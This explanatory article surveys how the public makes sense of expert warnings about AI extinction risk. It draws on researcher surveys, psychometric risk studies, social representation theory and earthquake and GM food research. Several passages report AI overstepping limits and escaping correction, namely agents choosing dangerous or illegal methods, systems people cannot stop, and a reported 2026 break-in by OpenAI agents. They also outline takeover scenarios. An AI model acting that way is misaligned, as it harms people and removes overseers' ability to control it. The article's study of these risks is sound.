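# How the public makes sense of expert warnings about advanced AI

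## What the warnings say and how public understanding of them is studied

Expert warnings about advanced AI are public statements by scientists, AI developers or their staff that AI systems could cause grave harm, in the worst case human extinction. They have reached a general audience since about 2014. Those giving the warnings include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research today's systems build on, and current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems. Few members of the public read the technical arguments. Most people hear of the danger in news reports, films and conversation, compare it with the chatbots they use for letters or homework, and form an idea of what the experts mean. Psychologists, pollsters and media researchers have studied these ideas, but their methods often give different answers, partly because the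 researchers disagree about what counts as understanding a danger that nobody has experienced.

### What the experts claim

The claim most particular to AI is that people could lose control of it, meaning that AI systems would act against people's wishes and people could not stop or correct them. Companies now give work to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers with little step-by-step direction. A person sets the goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it and may choose a dangerous or illegal method that nobody thought to forbid. The Los Angeles Times explained in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that the more work people hand over, the more harm such a choice can do. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on society-wide risks from AI, told the newspaper that people already delegate "life-or-death decisions like who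 to kill in a war".

Stronger versions of the argument add that a system could come to outdo people at nearly everything and then remain beyond their control. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a near-term, catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Irreversibility is central to the argument because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, as engineers do when they change a plane's design after a crash. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* lists their premises: nothing caps machine ability at the human level, a system that can rewrite itself need not keep the goals its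 makers trained into it, and engineers cannot read a plan off a neural network because its inner workings come from training, not design.

Misuse can happen even when an AI system follows instructions, since someone could ask it for help with a virus or a cyberattack and get it. Hinton did not separate this danger from that of AI acting against instructions when he told the BBC in September 2026, as International Business Times reported, that AI could design viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks and "cause complete chaos just by talking to people".

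Experts warn that either route could lead to human extinction. Company heads have spoken of this too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Many experts prefer the broader term existential risk, which covers both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An example of the second is people living on for centuries with no say over their own affairs. Most of the percentages reported in the news cover both outcomes, though headlines tend to mention only extinction.

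Ordinary listeners have little to help them picture what the warnings describe, because loss of control over AI has no past case. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," Hinton said in the BBC interview. The nearest thing to a precedent dates from the summer of 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but a computer break-in gives little idea of how everyone might die. Even hazards with long records are hard to predict. The psychologists Joffe and O'Connor (2013) recall in *Risk Society and Representations of Risks* that engineers in Tōhoku, Japan, had centuries of earthquakes to go by and prepared for a magnitude between 7 and 8, but the earthquake of March 2011 reached 9.

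AI also has no visible equivalent of floodwater or a nuclear plant's cooling towers. An AI model is an enormous file of numbers that runs on computers in data centres, and the part people see is a chat window, which is usually helpful.

Experts also disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe, so a listener who asks several of them will hear somewhat different lists of possibilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which tested 241 language models on a question from surveys of researchers, offered the models four possible primary causes, only one of which was loss of control. Hinton gave his own list, then said there were "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to".

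### How far the experts agree

Experts who accept that the danger exists give very different estimates of its probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gathers estimates that range from 10 to 20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports three more. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, gave more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming that governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. Averaging these figures would not make sense because they rest on different time frames and assumptions. They may also refer to different outcomes,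 since *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

People who volunteer a number in public are an unrepresentative sample. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that filmed interviews with 22 current and former AI laboratory employees, acknowledged that this was true of its own series because it had found the interviewees through its contacts and safety teams were overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

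Surveys gather views from a wider range of experts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of its survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the 2024 round came out only in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes how it worked. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

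*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round, along with the question's wording. The median has since doubled to 10%, while the mean has barely moved. The change in the median may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to choose round numbers for guesses like these, and a modest shift in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%. Respondents disagreed widely, with individual answers in 2023 ranging from 0% to 100%.

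A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed much the same profession and got a very different impression. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to answer the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes sorting the answers by hand with her colleagues. Of 3,718 answers, about 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% other misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs.

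Karanam offers this as a corrective to the headlines, and it does refute the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But the 3% counts only answers about extinction. Related fears also came up, with 4.0% of answers concerning the alignment and control of AI systems and 1.0% concerning human disempowerment. Because one answer could fall under several headings, the three together account for at most 8.4% of answers, which is still a small minority.

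The two surveys do not contradict each other. AI Impacts collected prompted answers, which people give to a question that names the risk. UCL collected unprompted answers, which measure salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind or how high people rank it among problems. A homeowner whose first worry is the mortgage may still think a fire likely enough to pay for insurance. Portfolio makes a similar point, and other answers in the AI Impacts survey support it. The survey's median was 10%, but only 46% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in a powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83% for AI that spreads false information.

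The wording of a survey question can change the answers. In the 2023 round, the share of respondents who put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on how the question was asked, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that even asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. AI Impacts replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's robustness. The critics are right to distrust the exact figure, but the general pattern is harder to dismiss, since respondents could write zero and about half of them, in 2024, wrote 10% or more. There are better reasons for caution. Nine in ten of the people contacted never replied, and the sample probably includes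 too few people from the leading companies, who publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

Both surveys also predate the events of 2026, and there is little newer evidence. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. The Romanian site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Still, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Plausibility is looser than probability, so these answers cannot show whether estimates have risen since 2024.

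### What counts as understanding

If researchers' estimates range from zero to certainty, it is hard to say what the public ought to believe. This is a problem for the older approach, risk perception research, which measures how individuals judge the likelihood, severity and acceptability of hazards. In the kind of study Joffe and O'Connor have in mind, researchers ask people how likely a harm is to happen to them, compare the answers with scientists' estimates and attribute any gap to public error. For instance, they might conclude that people fear flying too much and driving too little. On this view, people understand a risk if they judge it roughly as experts do.

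Joffe and O'Connor see the deficit model behind much of this work. This is the view that the public differs from experts because it lacks information. On this view, understanding means knowing the facts, and the way to improve it is to supply more of them. Their counterexample is a 1993 study of smoking among disadvantaged single mothers. The women already knew that smoking was bad for them, but had decided that the relief it gave them from the strain of their circumstances was worth the damage.

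The deficit model has a further difficulty with AI because it needs an agreed correct answer against which to judge the public. Some researchers would support a risk estimate of 2%, and others one of 40%. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the median audience member chose the 40 to 60% band, compared with the researchers' 5% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives several likely reasons for the gap, including who attends such events, a small change in the question and more than two years of progress in AI. The comparison cannot show whether the audience misjudged the risk.

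This contrast is a little unfair to risk perception research, and Joffe and O'Connor admit that they have sharpened it. Psychologists in that tradition, including Paul Slovic, have come to treat feelings as central. Numerical judgements also let researchers compare countries or years, which is difficult with interviews.

Joffe and O'Connor favour the theory of social representations, which the social psychologist Serge Moscovici set out in 1961 in a study of how psychoanalysis entered everyday talk in France. A social representation is a shared everyday understanding of something, which a group forms by communicating and which includes ideas, images and feelings. Groups form different representations of the same thing, as Catholics, communists and urban liberals did with psychoanalysis.

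Moscovici described two processes by which people make a strange thing familiar. Anchoring means fitting something new into a category people already have, and is unrelated to the anchoring bias in number estimates. Objectification means giving an abstract idea a concrete form, such as an image, a character or something one can point to. In Japanese myth, giant catfish under the ground cause earthquakes. People no longer take the story literally, but official earthquake information still uses pictures of catfish, which Japanese readers immediately connect with earthquakes. Later researchers built on these ideas with the theory of collective symbolic coping, which describes how a public responds to a new technology in four steps, from first awareness to normalisation.

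Feelings play a part in this from the start. Moscovici held that social representations arise when something threatens a group's identity or way of life, and that a familiar picture helps make the threat feel manageable. Joffe found in the 1990s that people often saw AIDS as a disease of gay men or foreigners, which made their own risk seem smaller.

In this approach, people understand a danger when they share a picture of it that they can use in conversation, feel something about and act on, whether or not the picture is accurate. Leaving accuracy out is convenient where experts disagree, and it keeps researchers from treating everything unscientific as a mistake. But it is also a serious limitation, because if loss of control is a real prospect, it matters a good deal whether the popular picture leads people to look for the danger where it could actually arise, and the theory offers no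 way to judge that.

### A truck driver's two pictures of AI

In a poll reported by *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press story that ran in the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten Americans called it highly important that the government keep AI under human control. The AP interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Alden, Minnesota, for the story in October 2026. His first concern was jobs, including his own. He said he could just see "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7 ...".

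Theusch anchors AI, a technology with many uses, by putting it in a category that any driver knows, the machine that takes over a worker's job. He objectifies it as the line of trucks on a motorway in his own state, which anyone could watch from a bridge.

Later in the story, Theusch talks about a different fear, loss of control. "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody," he said. "People relate to that." He anchors this new and shapeless fear in the tale of the creation that turns on its makers, which is much older than computers, and the film supplies a concrete object, a robot that kills. When he says people relate to it, he assumes that the reporter and the readers will recognise the image without explanation, and a representation is social in that sense.

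Like the experts' argument, the film centers on machines that people cannot stop and that kill on a vast scale. It adds metal bodies and a war, which the argument does not require, and leaves out the undramatic beginning, in which an agent pursues a goal that somebody gave it. Experts also mention such films, if only to reject the comparison. One researcher in the UCL survey, who worried about what people would do with AI, explicitly ruled out a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", referring to the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* series.

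A believer in the deficit model would treat the film as an error and correct it with a fact sheet. A risk perception researcher would ask Theusch for a probability, but he has none, saying, "I don't know where it's going to land." Someone who studies social representations would be more interested in what he said next, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", and in his last remark, that AI is "going to evolve". He talks about AI somewhat as people talk about the weather. Joffe and O'Connor found similar fatalism among people in earthquake zones who knew of precautions but thought them useless.

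This interpretation rests on a few sentences that reporters picked from a longer conversation. The story does not include their questions, so Theusch may have brought up robots himself or been replying to a question about human control.

### What each method can show

If Theusch had spoken only to a pollster, the record would show a survey answer, such as "extremely important", and would not mention trucks. Researchers who study public views of AI rely mainly on six methods, and each leaves something out.

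| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Poll question | How many people in a population choose a given answer, and how that number changes over the years | Whether they would have thought of the risk unprompted, or what they picture when they agree |
| Open question | What comes to mind first, in people's own words | How seriously people take the things they leave out; the totals also depend on how coders sort the answers |
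| Free association | The images and feelings that people connect with a word | How common those connections are in a whole country, since samples are usually small |
| Focus group | How people build an account together, and which comparisons they take up or reject | What members think in private; a confident speaker can steer the rest |
| Media content analysis | Which images and comparisons the news or films put in front of people, and how often | What audiences make of them |
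| Experiment | Whether a message changes people's answers, because chance alone decides who sees it | Whether the change lasts, or would occur amid the competing messages of ordinary life |

Free association is probably the least familiar of these methods. In the version Joffe and O'Connor describe, the researcher gives participants a sheet with four empty boxes and asks them to write or draw the first four words, feelings or images that a term brings to mind. The interview that follows keeps to what they put in the boxes, to minimize the influence of the researcher's own ideas.

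Joffe's team used this method on earthquakes with 48 people in each of Seattle, Izmir and Osaka, and also gave them an ordinary questionnaire. The questionnaire showed that people in all three cities were well aware of the danger but had taken, on average, fewer than half of nineteen protective steps. In Izmir, the interviews pointed to a reason other than laziness or disbelief. People there spoke of corrupt builders and negligent officials, and of homes so badly built that nothing they did themselves would help.

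## Familiar and unfamiliar hazards: what risk research found from the 1970s to the 2020s

Car crashes kill far more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues tried to explain such mismatches by asking members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies. Their approach is called psychometric because it turns psychological judgements into numbers, and hundreds of later studies have drawn on it.

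### Thirty hazards and nine scales

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study almost unchanged with 75 American adults recruited online in August 2013. They kept the original list of 30 items, which runs from handguns and smoking to bicycles and food colouring. Some participants ranked the items by benefit to society, and others ranked them by risk of death. They then gave the lowest item 10 points and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed five times as risky as the safest one got 50. Finally, participants said whether each risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be.

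Next, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well science knows it, and whether skill or care can prevent harm. The other four covered whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

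The researchers average the ratings for each hazard and look for scales that rise and fall together. For example, when people rate a hazard as new, they also tend to think that those exposed know little about it. Factor analysis replaces such overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. A loading between −1 and 1 shows how closely each scale follows a factor. In the 2013 data, two factors captured 84% of the variation, and a third would have added only 6%. Researchers call the first factor "the unknown" because it combines newness, delayed harm and lack of knowledge. They call the second "dread" because it combines gut fear, lack of control and the potential to kill many people at once.

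The two factors are the axes of a plot on which each hazard is a point. A hazard's score on a factor is based on its nine ratings, each expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all 30 hazards. Each of these numbers is multiplied by the scale's loading on that factor, and the total is divided by the sum of the squared loadings. An average hazard scores 0, and a hazard one standard deviation above average scores 1.

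### Cars, nuclear power and food colouring

Fox-Glassman and Weber show the positions only on a graph, but they publish the averages and loadings needed to calculate them. The table gives these figures for three of the hazards.

| Scale, with the meaning of a 7 | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power | Food colouring | Loading on the unknown | Loading on dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 3.04 | 5.08 | 3.47 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
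| Delayed harm | 2.23 | 4.39 | 5.65 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to the people exposed | 2.14 | 3.59 | 5.04 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 2.15 | 2.47 | 3.23 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | 4.41 | 2.19 | 4.18 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | 5.70 | 3.73 | 4.07 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 4.10 | 5.97 | 2.56 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 2.56 | 5.28 | 2.06 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 4.68 | 5.71 | 2.60 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

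Motor vehicles score about −0.7 on the unknown factor and 0.3 on dread, so people see them as well understood and about as dreaded as the average hazard. Food colouring scores 2.1 on the unknown factor and −0.5 on dread. Nuclear power scores 0.8 on the unknown factor but 2.9 on dread, so its reputation in 2013 owed much more to fear of an uncontrollable disaster than to a sense that its risks were unknown. Participants thought scientists understood those risks about as well as they understood the risks of the average hazard. In 1978 nuclear power had scored very high on both factors, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown factor.

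These results do not support the common assumption that unfamiliarity is frightening in itself. On the scale of overall risk, where the safest item gets 10, nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, but food colouring only 17. Handguns, a familiar hazard, scored highest at 77. Across all 30 hazards, perceived risk was higher for those that scored higher on dread and lower for those that scored higher on the unknown. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight traits constant, newer hazards were perceived as riskier, but this estimate is uncertain because the nine traits overlap and there were only 30 hazards.

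The ranking of the hazards by risk changed little in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. The make-up of the factors changed more, with lack of control belonging mainly to the "unknown" factor in 1978 and mainly to the "dread" factor in 2013. Participants called the current level of risk acceptable in 66% of their judgements in 2013, compared with 40% in 1978, either because people had become more accepting or because the second sample was more accepting to begin with. Both samples were small, and the first came from a single civic organisation, so only the broad pattern deserves much trust.

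The plane also describes average ratings, which may not match how any one person thinks. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested 382 people on 24 hazards, nine of them newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared again in the averages but had only modest support in individuals' answers. Individuals instead showed a very strong tendency to see less risk where they saw more benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber had found no such link, but in their study different people judged the risks and the benefits.

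### Where AI might fall

AI was not on the 1978 list, but Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, included it among 1,004 sources of risk that people rated on the same nine traits. The two-dimensional plane of dread and unknown risk seems less well supported with so many hazards. One dimension, close to dread, explained the most variation in the ratings and correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought each item was. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match the old unknown factor well. For instance, newness was at least as closely related to the first dimension as to the second. A hazard's position on the unknown axis is therefore less informative in this larger set than it was in the original set of 30.

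Ratings of "artificial intelligence" are also hard to interpret because people may picture different things. Someone who thinks of a chatbot will probably call the risk voluntary, controllable and rarely fatal. Someone who thinks of the experts' worst case would have reason to call it involuntary, uncontrollable and likely to be fatal, as well as new and capable of killing huge numbers at once. Those are most of the traits that put nuclear power at the far end of the dread axis. If half of a sample has each picture in mind, the average rating will fall between the two and describe neither group. To place loss of control on the plane, a study would have to name it, and many participants would then be answering a prompt about something they had never considered.

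### Why a small accident can alarm more than a large one

The ratings describe hazards in general, but public alarm usually follows a particular event. In *Perception of risk* (Science, 1987), Slovic observed that a train crash can kill dozens of people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone already knows that trains sometimes crash and roughly why. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may kill nobody and still cause widespread alarm if it has what Slovic called signal value, meaning that people take it as a sign that worse is on the way.

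The standard example is Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Nobody died in the accident, but its effects reached well beyond the company that ran the plant. It led to stricter regulation, higher costs and stronger opposition to nuclear power.

This reaction may be reasonable. One more crash on a railway that has had 1,000 changes the estimated crash rate by about 0.1 per cent. A new kind of plant may have no accident record, only the engineers' calculation that an accident is extremely unlikely. If one happens in the first few years, people have good reason to doubt the calculation and the engineers who made it, even if nobody was hurt. How much doubt is reasonable depends on details the public rarely has. Still, people who respond to what an accident reveals are using information that the death toll leaves out. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents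 is an obvious candidate for this interpretation.

Most people learn of an accident from somebody else, and what they hear depends on who passes it on. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why some risks that technical experts consider minor cause strong public concern and large effects on society and the economy. The question was close to Slovic's, and he was one of the co-authors. They answered with an analogy to radio. An event sends out signals, and scientists, journalists, officials, campaign groups and friends act as relay stations that can strengthen or weaken them.

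Suppose a chemical plant has a small leak. A local reporter finds that the company knew about the faulty valve, campaigners connect the leak with a disaster abroad, and an agency that had said nothing calls a press conference. In this first stage, all of them affect the information people receive. The second stage begins when people act on it. Residents sue, house prices fall and the government orders inspections of similar plants, including ones that have never leaked. Kasperson and colleagues stress these secondary effects, which can spread far from the original event and cost much more than it did. The same process can also reduce attention to a hazard. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, but there is no company to blame for it and nothing for television crews to film, so it attracts little attention relative to the harm it does.

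The framework is more useful for describing a past controversy than for predicting the next one, because it does not specify which stations will strengthen a signal. The word "amplification" implies that the signal had a correct level to begin with, usually the experts' assessment. That may be a fair assumption for radon or a chemical leak, but experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty, so nobody can say whether news coverage overstates or understates the danger.

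### Knowing about earthquakes without preparing

Alarm about a hazard is also a poor predictor of what people do about it. For *Social Representations of Earthquakes* (2013), Joffe, Rossetto and colleagues interviewed 144 people in Seattle, Izmir and Osaka in late 2008 and early 2009, in groups balanced by age, sex and income. None of the three cities had suffered a badly damaging earthquake in recent decades. The participants knew that earthquakes were a serious danger where they lived, but did little about it.

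The participants knew only that the interview would be about environmental issues. Before anyone mentioned earthquakes, they chose the five hazards that threatened them most from a list of 20. Earthquakes came first in Osaka, third in Izmir and fifth in Seattle, where the economy, cancer, crime and terrorism ranked higher. The free association exercise came next, and the questionnaire about the 19 precautions came last.

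On average, people in Seattle had taken 9.2 of the precautions, people in Osaka 6.8 and people in Izmir 5.3. The more popular precautions were cheap, such as storing water or learning how to turn off the gas. Only 15 of the 144 people had strengthened the structure of their homes, and none of those 15 lived in Izmir. Income made no significant difference. Most people had heard what they could do, since about nine in ten in each city mentioned protective measures without being asked.

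Most of them also said, often in the same interview, that nothing they did would help. The reasons for this fatalism differed between cities. In Seattle and Osaka, people described earthquakes as acts of nature beyond human influence. "If an earthquake is going to occur, there's nothing I can do about it," said a 40-year-old man in Seattle. A 70-year-old woman in Osaka thought the government's efforts to predict earthquakes were hopeless too, because "we cannot defeat nature". In Izmir, more than half of the participants referred to God's will. Many there also blamed the corrupt builders and officials described earlier, and two thirds described Turkish society as immoral or incompetent. Religion did not always make people passive. Some felt that prayer protected them, and one woman said that Allah had already decided when the earthquake would come, so people always had to be ready.

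Joffe and colleagues suggest that fatalism, anxiety and distrust keep people from acting on what they know. This is plausible, but their figures do not fully support it. Participants in Osaka were the least likely to express any sense of control. Half of those in Izmir expressed one, yet they had taken the fewest precautions. Housing also complicates the comparison, because four in five Izmir participants lived in apartments and many rented. The study provides stronger evidence against the idea that fear leads people to prepare, since people who felt safer at home had taken slightly more precautions across the three cities. A single round of interviews cannot show whether they felt safer because they had prepared or were able to prepare because they were less frightened.

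The interviews also show how much difference a nearby disaster makes. The 1995 Kobe earthquake killed more than 6,400 people. It did very little direct damage in neighbouring Osaka, but most of the Osaka participants said it had changed how they saw their own risk. A 59-year-old man said it had made him realise that earthquakes were "not some other person's concern". Without such an event, even experienced populations can overlook a related danger. All three cities are on the coast and could be hit by a tsunami, but tsunamis ranked last of the 20 hazards in Seattle and Izmir and near the bottom in Osaka, about two years before the Tōhoku tsunami devastated northern Japan.

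### "Not me, others"

People often deal with a threat by believing that it mainly concerns somebody else, and the man in Osaka was giving up that belief. Joffe's research on AIDS described the pattern as "not me, the other is to blame". Joffe and O'Connor report the same pattern for other infectious diseases, climate change and earthquakes.

A related finding is optimistic bias, the tendency of people to think themselves less vulnerable than their peers. Early researchers treated it as an error of judgement. Joffe sees it as a defence against fear, which would explain why statistics do little to remove it. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in a survey, because both predict that people will rate their own risk as lower. Interviews give a better idea of how people maintain this belief. A 45-year-old woman said, "I don't live on the San Andreas fault; I live in Seattle!" Seattle also has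 faults. Some people in Osaka thought that earthquakes mostly killed people in poorer Asian countries.

Izmir was the exception. People there compared Turkey with Japan and western Europe and concluded that their own danger was greater. The pattern therefore seems to depend on people having some confidence in their own society. It also requires another group to carry the risk. A warning that AI could kill everyone leaves no such group, although people can still think of the danger as far in the future or as something that will not really happen.

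### Climate change and psychological distance

Psychological distance is a broader term for how remote something feels, whether in time, place or likelihood, or because it happens to people unlike oneself. Researchers have studied it most in the case of climate change. For years, campaigners and many psychologists assumed that people did too little about climate change because it seemed far off in time and place. Familiar images may have added to this sense of distance. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) points out that some of them make the problem seem abstract by showing it happening far away, to animals that most viewers have probably never encountered. The obvious remedy was to make climate change feel closer, for example with pictures of local floods.

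*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the research and found little support for the idea that people would act on climate change if it felt closer to them. Opinion polls show that most people already see it as happening now and nearby. Those who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer do not reliably lead to more action. The review is about action, which depends on money, habit and politics as well as on worry, so it does not prove that distance has no effect on how people feel.

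Distance may still affect how people reach a decision. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* reports two experiments that led participants to think of climate change as either near or far away. When judging the risks and deciding whether to support action, those who thought of it as far away relied more on how sceptical they were about climate change, while those who thought of it as near relied more on fear. This fits construal level theory, which holds that people think about remote things in general terms and near things in concrete ones. A message that makes a danger seem closer may therefore lead people to rely more on fear without making them more willing to act.

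How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. People can connect climate change with heatwaves and floods they have seen for themselves, which may be why so many already consider it near. Nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and cause a catastrophe. But AI is already on people's phones, so the technology can feel close while the danger experts describe feels remote.

### Does risk research treat the public as mistaken?

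Joffe and O'Connor object to more in this field than the comparison of public and expert probabilities. They think much research on risk perception is really research on "misperception", although experts themselves disagree and change their minds. They also object to the word "perception", because people don't perceive a pandemic or a warming climate the way they perceive a noise. People hear about such things from journalists, officials and neighbours, and respond as members of groups.

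No scientific measurement can show that somebody who dreads nuclear power is wrong to dread it, or that a benefit is worth a given number of deaths. Part of this criticism, though, is hard to reconcile with the rating studies. Fischhoff and his colleagues asked about dread in 1978, well before emotion became a popular subject in psychology. They also compared the task to voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or road safety, in which people must weigh values without all the facts. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* that lay people may lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts who think mainly in terms of deaths. The complaint that researchers study people in isolation does not apply to the social amplification framework, which is about what people and institutions pass on to each other.

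The critics have a better case on two other points. First, Joffe and O'Connor note that Slovic and his colleagues use "affect" to mean a slight sense that something is good or bad, a "faint whisper of emotion". The panic and grief that people in Izmir described are much stronger. Second, researchers choose the scales in advance. None of the nine scales covers whether a builder took bribes, so a rating study in Izmir could have shown dread and lack of control but not the reason for them.

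In Hussain and colleagues' study, the nine ratings predicted 82% of the differences in how risky people thought the 1,004 items were. A model based only on word associations, drawn from a large collection of free associations, predicted 75%. Combining the two predicted 91%, so the associations contain some information about risk that the ratings miss. This result favours using both kinds of research, but it also suggests that the ratings, despite critics' doubts, capture much of what makes one hazard seem worse than another.

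### Abstract, unobservable and never experienced

Research in both traditions tends to group together three properties that can make a danger hard to grasp. In later versions of the psychometric studies, the "unknown" factor covers harms that are unobservable, new, delayed or poorly understood by science. Writers on climate change often use "abstract" and "distant" interchangeably. The properties can occur separately, and each causes a different difficulty.

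A danger is abstract if people can't point to a single object, place or moment and say that it is the danger. Climate change is abstract because it is a shift in averages over decades. Many people have lived through floods and hot summers, but neither is climate change itself. People need a concrete stand-in to talk about it, and objectification provides one.

Radiation is different because a dose is a physical event at a particular place and time, and doctors have treated many people who suffered one. But human senses cannot detect radiation. A Geiger counter solves that problem in a way an image does not, but only if people trust whoever reads it to them.

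The fault off the coast near Seattle last produced a giant earthquake in about 1700. Another would be concrete and easy to notice, and anybody can imagine a falling building. But nobody alive has been through one there, so people rely on what they know of other disasters, and several of the Seattle participants pictured an aftermath like Hurricane Katrina's. People also have more to learn from when an event is new only to them than when it has never happened to anyone. Seattle residents can learn from the Kobe earthquake, but people living beside the first nuclear reactor had no earlier example.

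Loss of control over AI combines all three difficulties. It is abstract because it is a relation between people and machines, not an object. It is partly unobservable because engineers cannot simply read a system's goals from the numbers inside it. And it has never happened on the scale that experts fear. Film robots make the idea easier to picture but do not help anyone detect a real case. Better tests of AI systems might, but most people would have to take the testers' word for the results. Because there is no precedent on that scale, people can only compare it with other events and technologies, and the comparison they choose affects what they expect.

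## Genetic modification in the 1990s: how a public pictured a technology it had not met

Genetic engineering dates from 1973, but in much of Europe it became a public controversy only in the later 1990s, after imports of genetically modified (GM) crops began and Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Hardly anyone in Europe had knowingly eaten GM food or seen a GM crop growing, so people knew the technology from the news, much as most people now know about loss of control over AI. Social scientists were already tracking policy, press coverage and opinion in more than a dozen countries, so this is the best-documented case of a public forming an everyday understanding of a technology that the media presented as potentially harmful.

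### From first news to common sense

Wolfgang Wagner, Nicole Kronberger and Franz Seifert used this material in *Collective symbolic coping with new technology* (2002), which extended the theory of social representations to explain how people form views about things like genes. Most people are not curious about every new invention, but eventually a colleague mentions one or a pollster asks about it. Kronberger, Holtz and Wagner (2011), in *Consequences of media information uptake and deliberation*, argue that people then need only enough understanding to feel sure of their judgement, which can be rudimentary. They get this understanding from the media and from talking to people like themselves.

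The theory divides this process into four steps. In the first, awareness, some event makes the technology a public issue. News coverage or political activity should rise steeply, and then fewer survey respondents should say they have never heard of the technology or have no opinion on it.

The second step is divergence, when journalists, companies and campaigners offer competing images and people try out several of them. Showing this would require counting the different images in news articles or in people's own words and finding that the number grew. In the third step, convergence, a few images take over. The count should then fall, and people who disagree about whether the technology is good should use the same images.

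In the last step, normalisation, the technology becomes an ordinary subject. We would then expect coverage to lose its alarmed tone and people to use the surviving images without explaining them.

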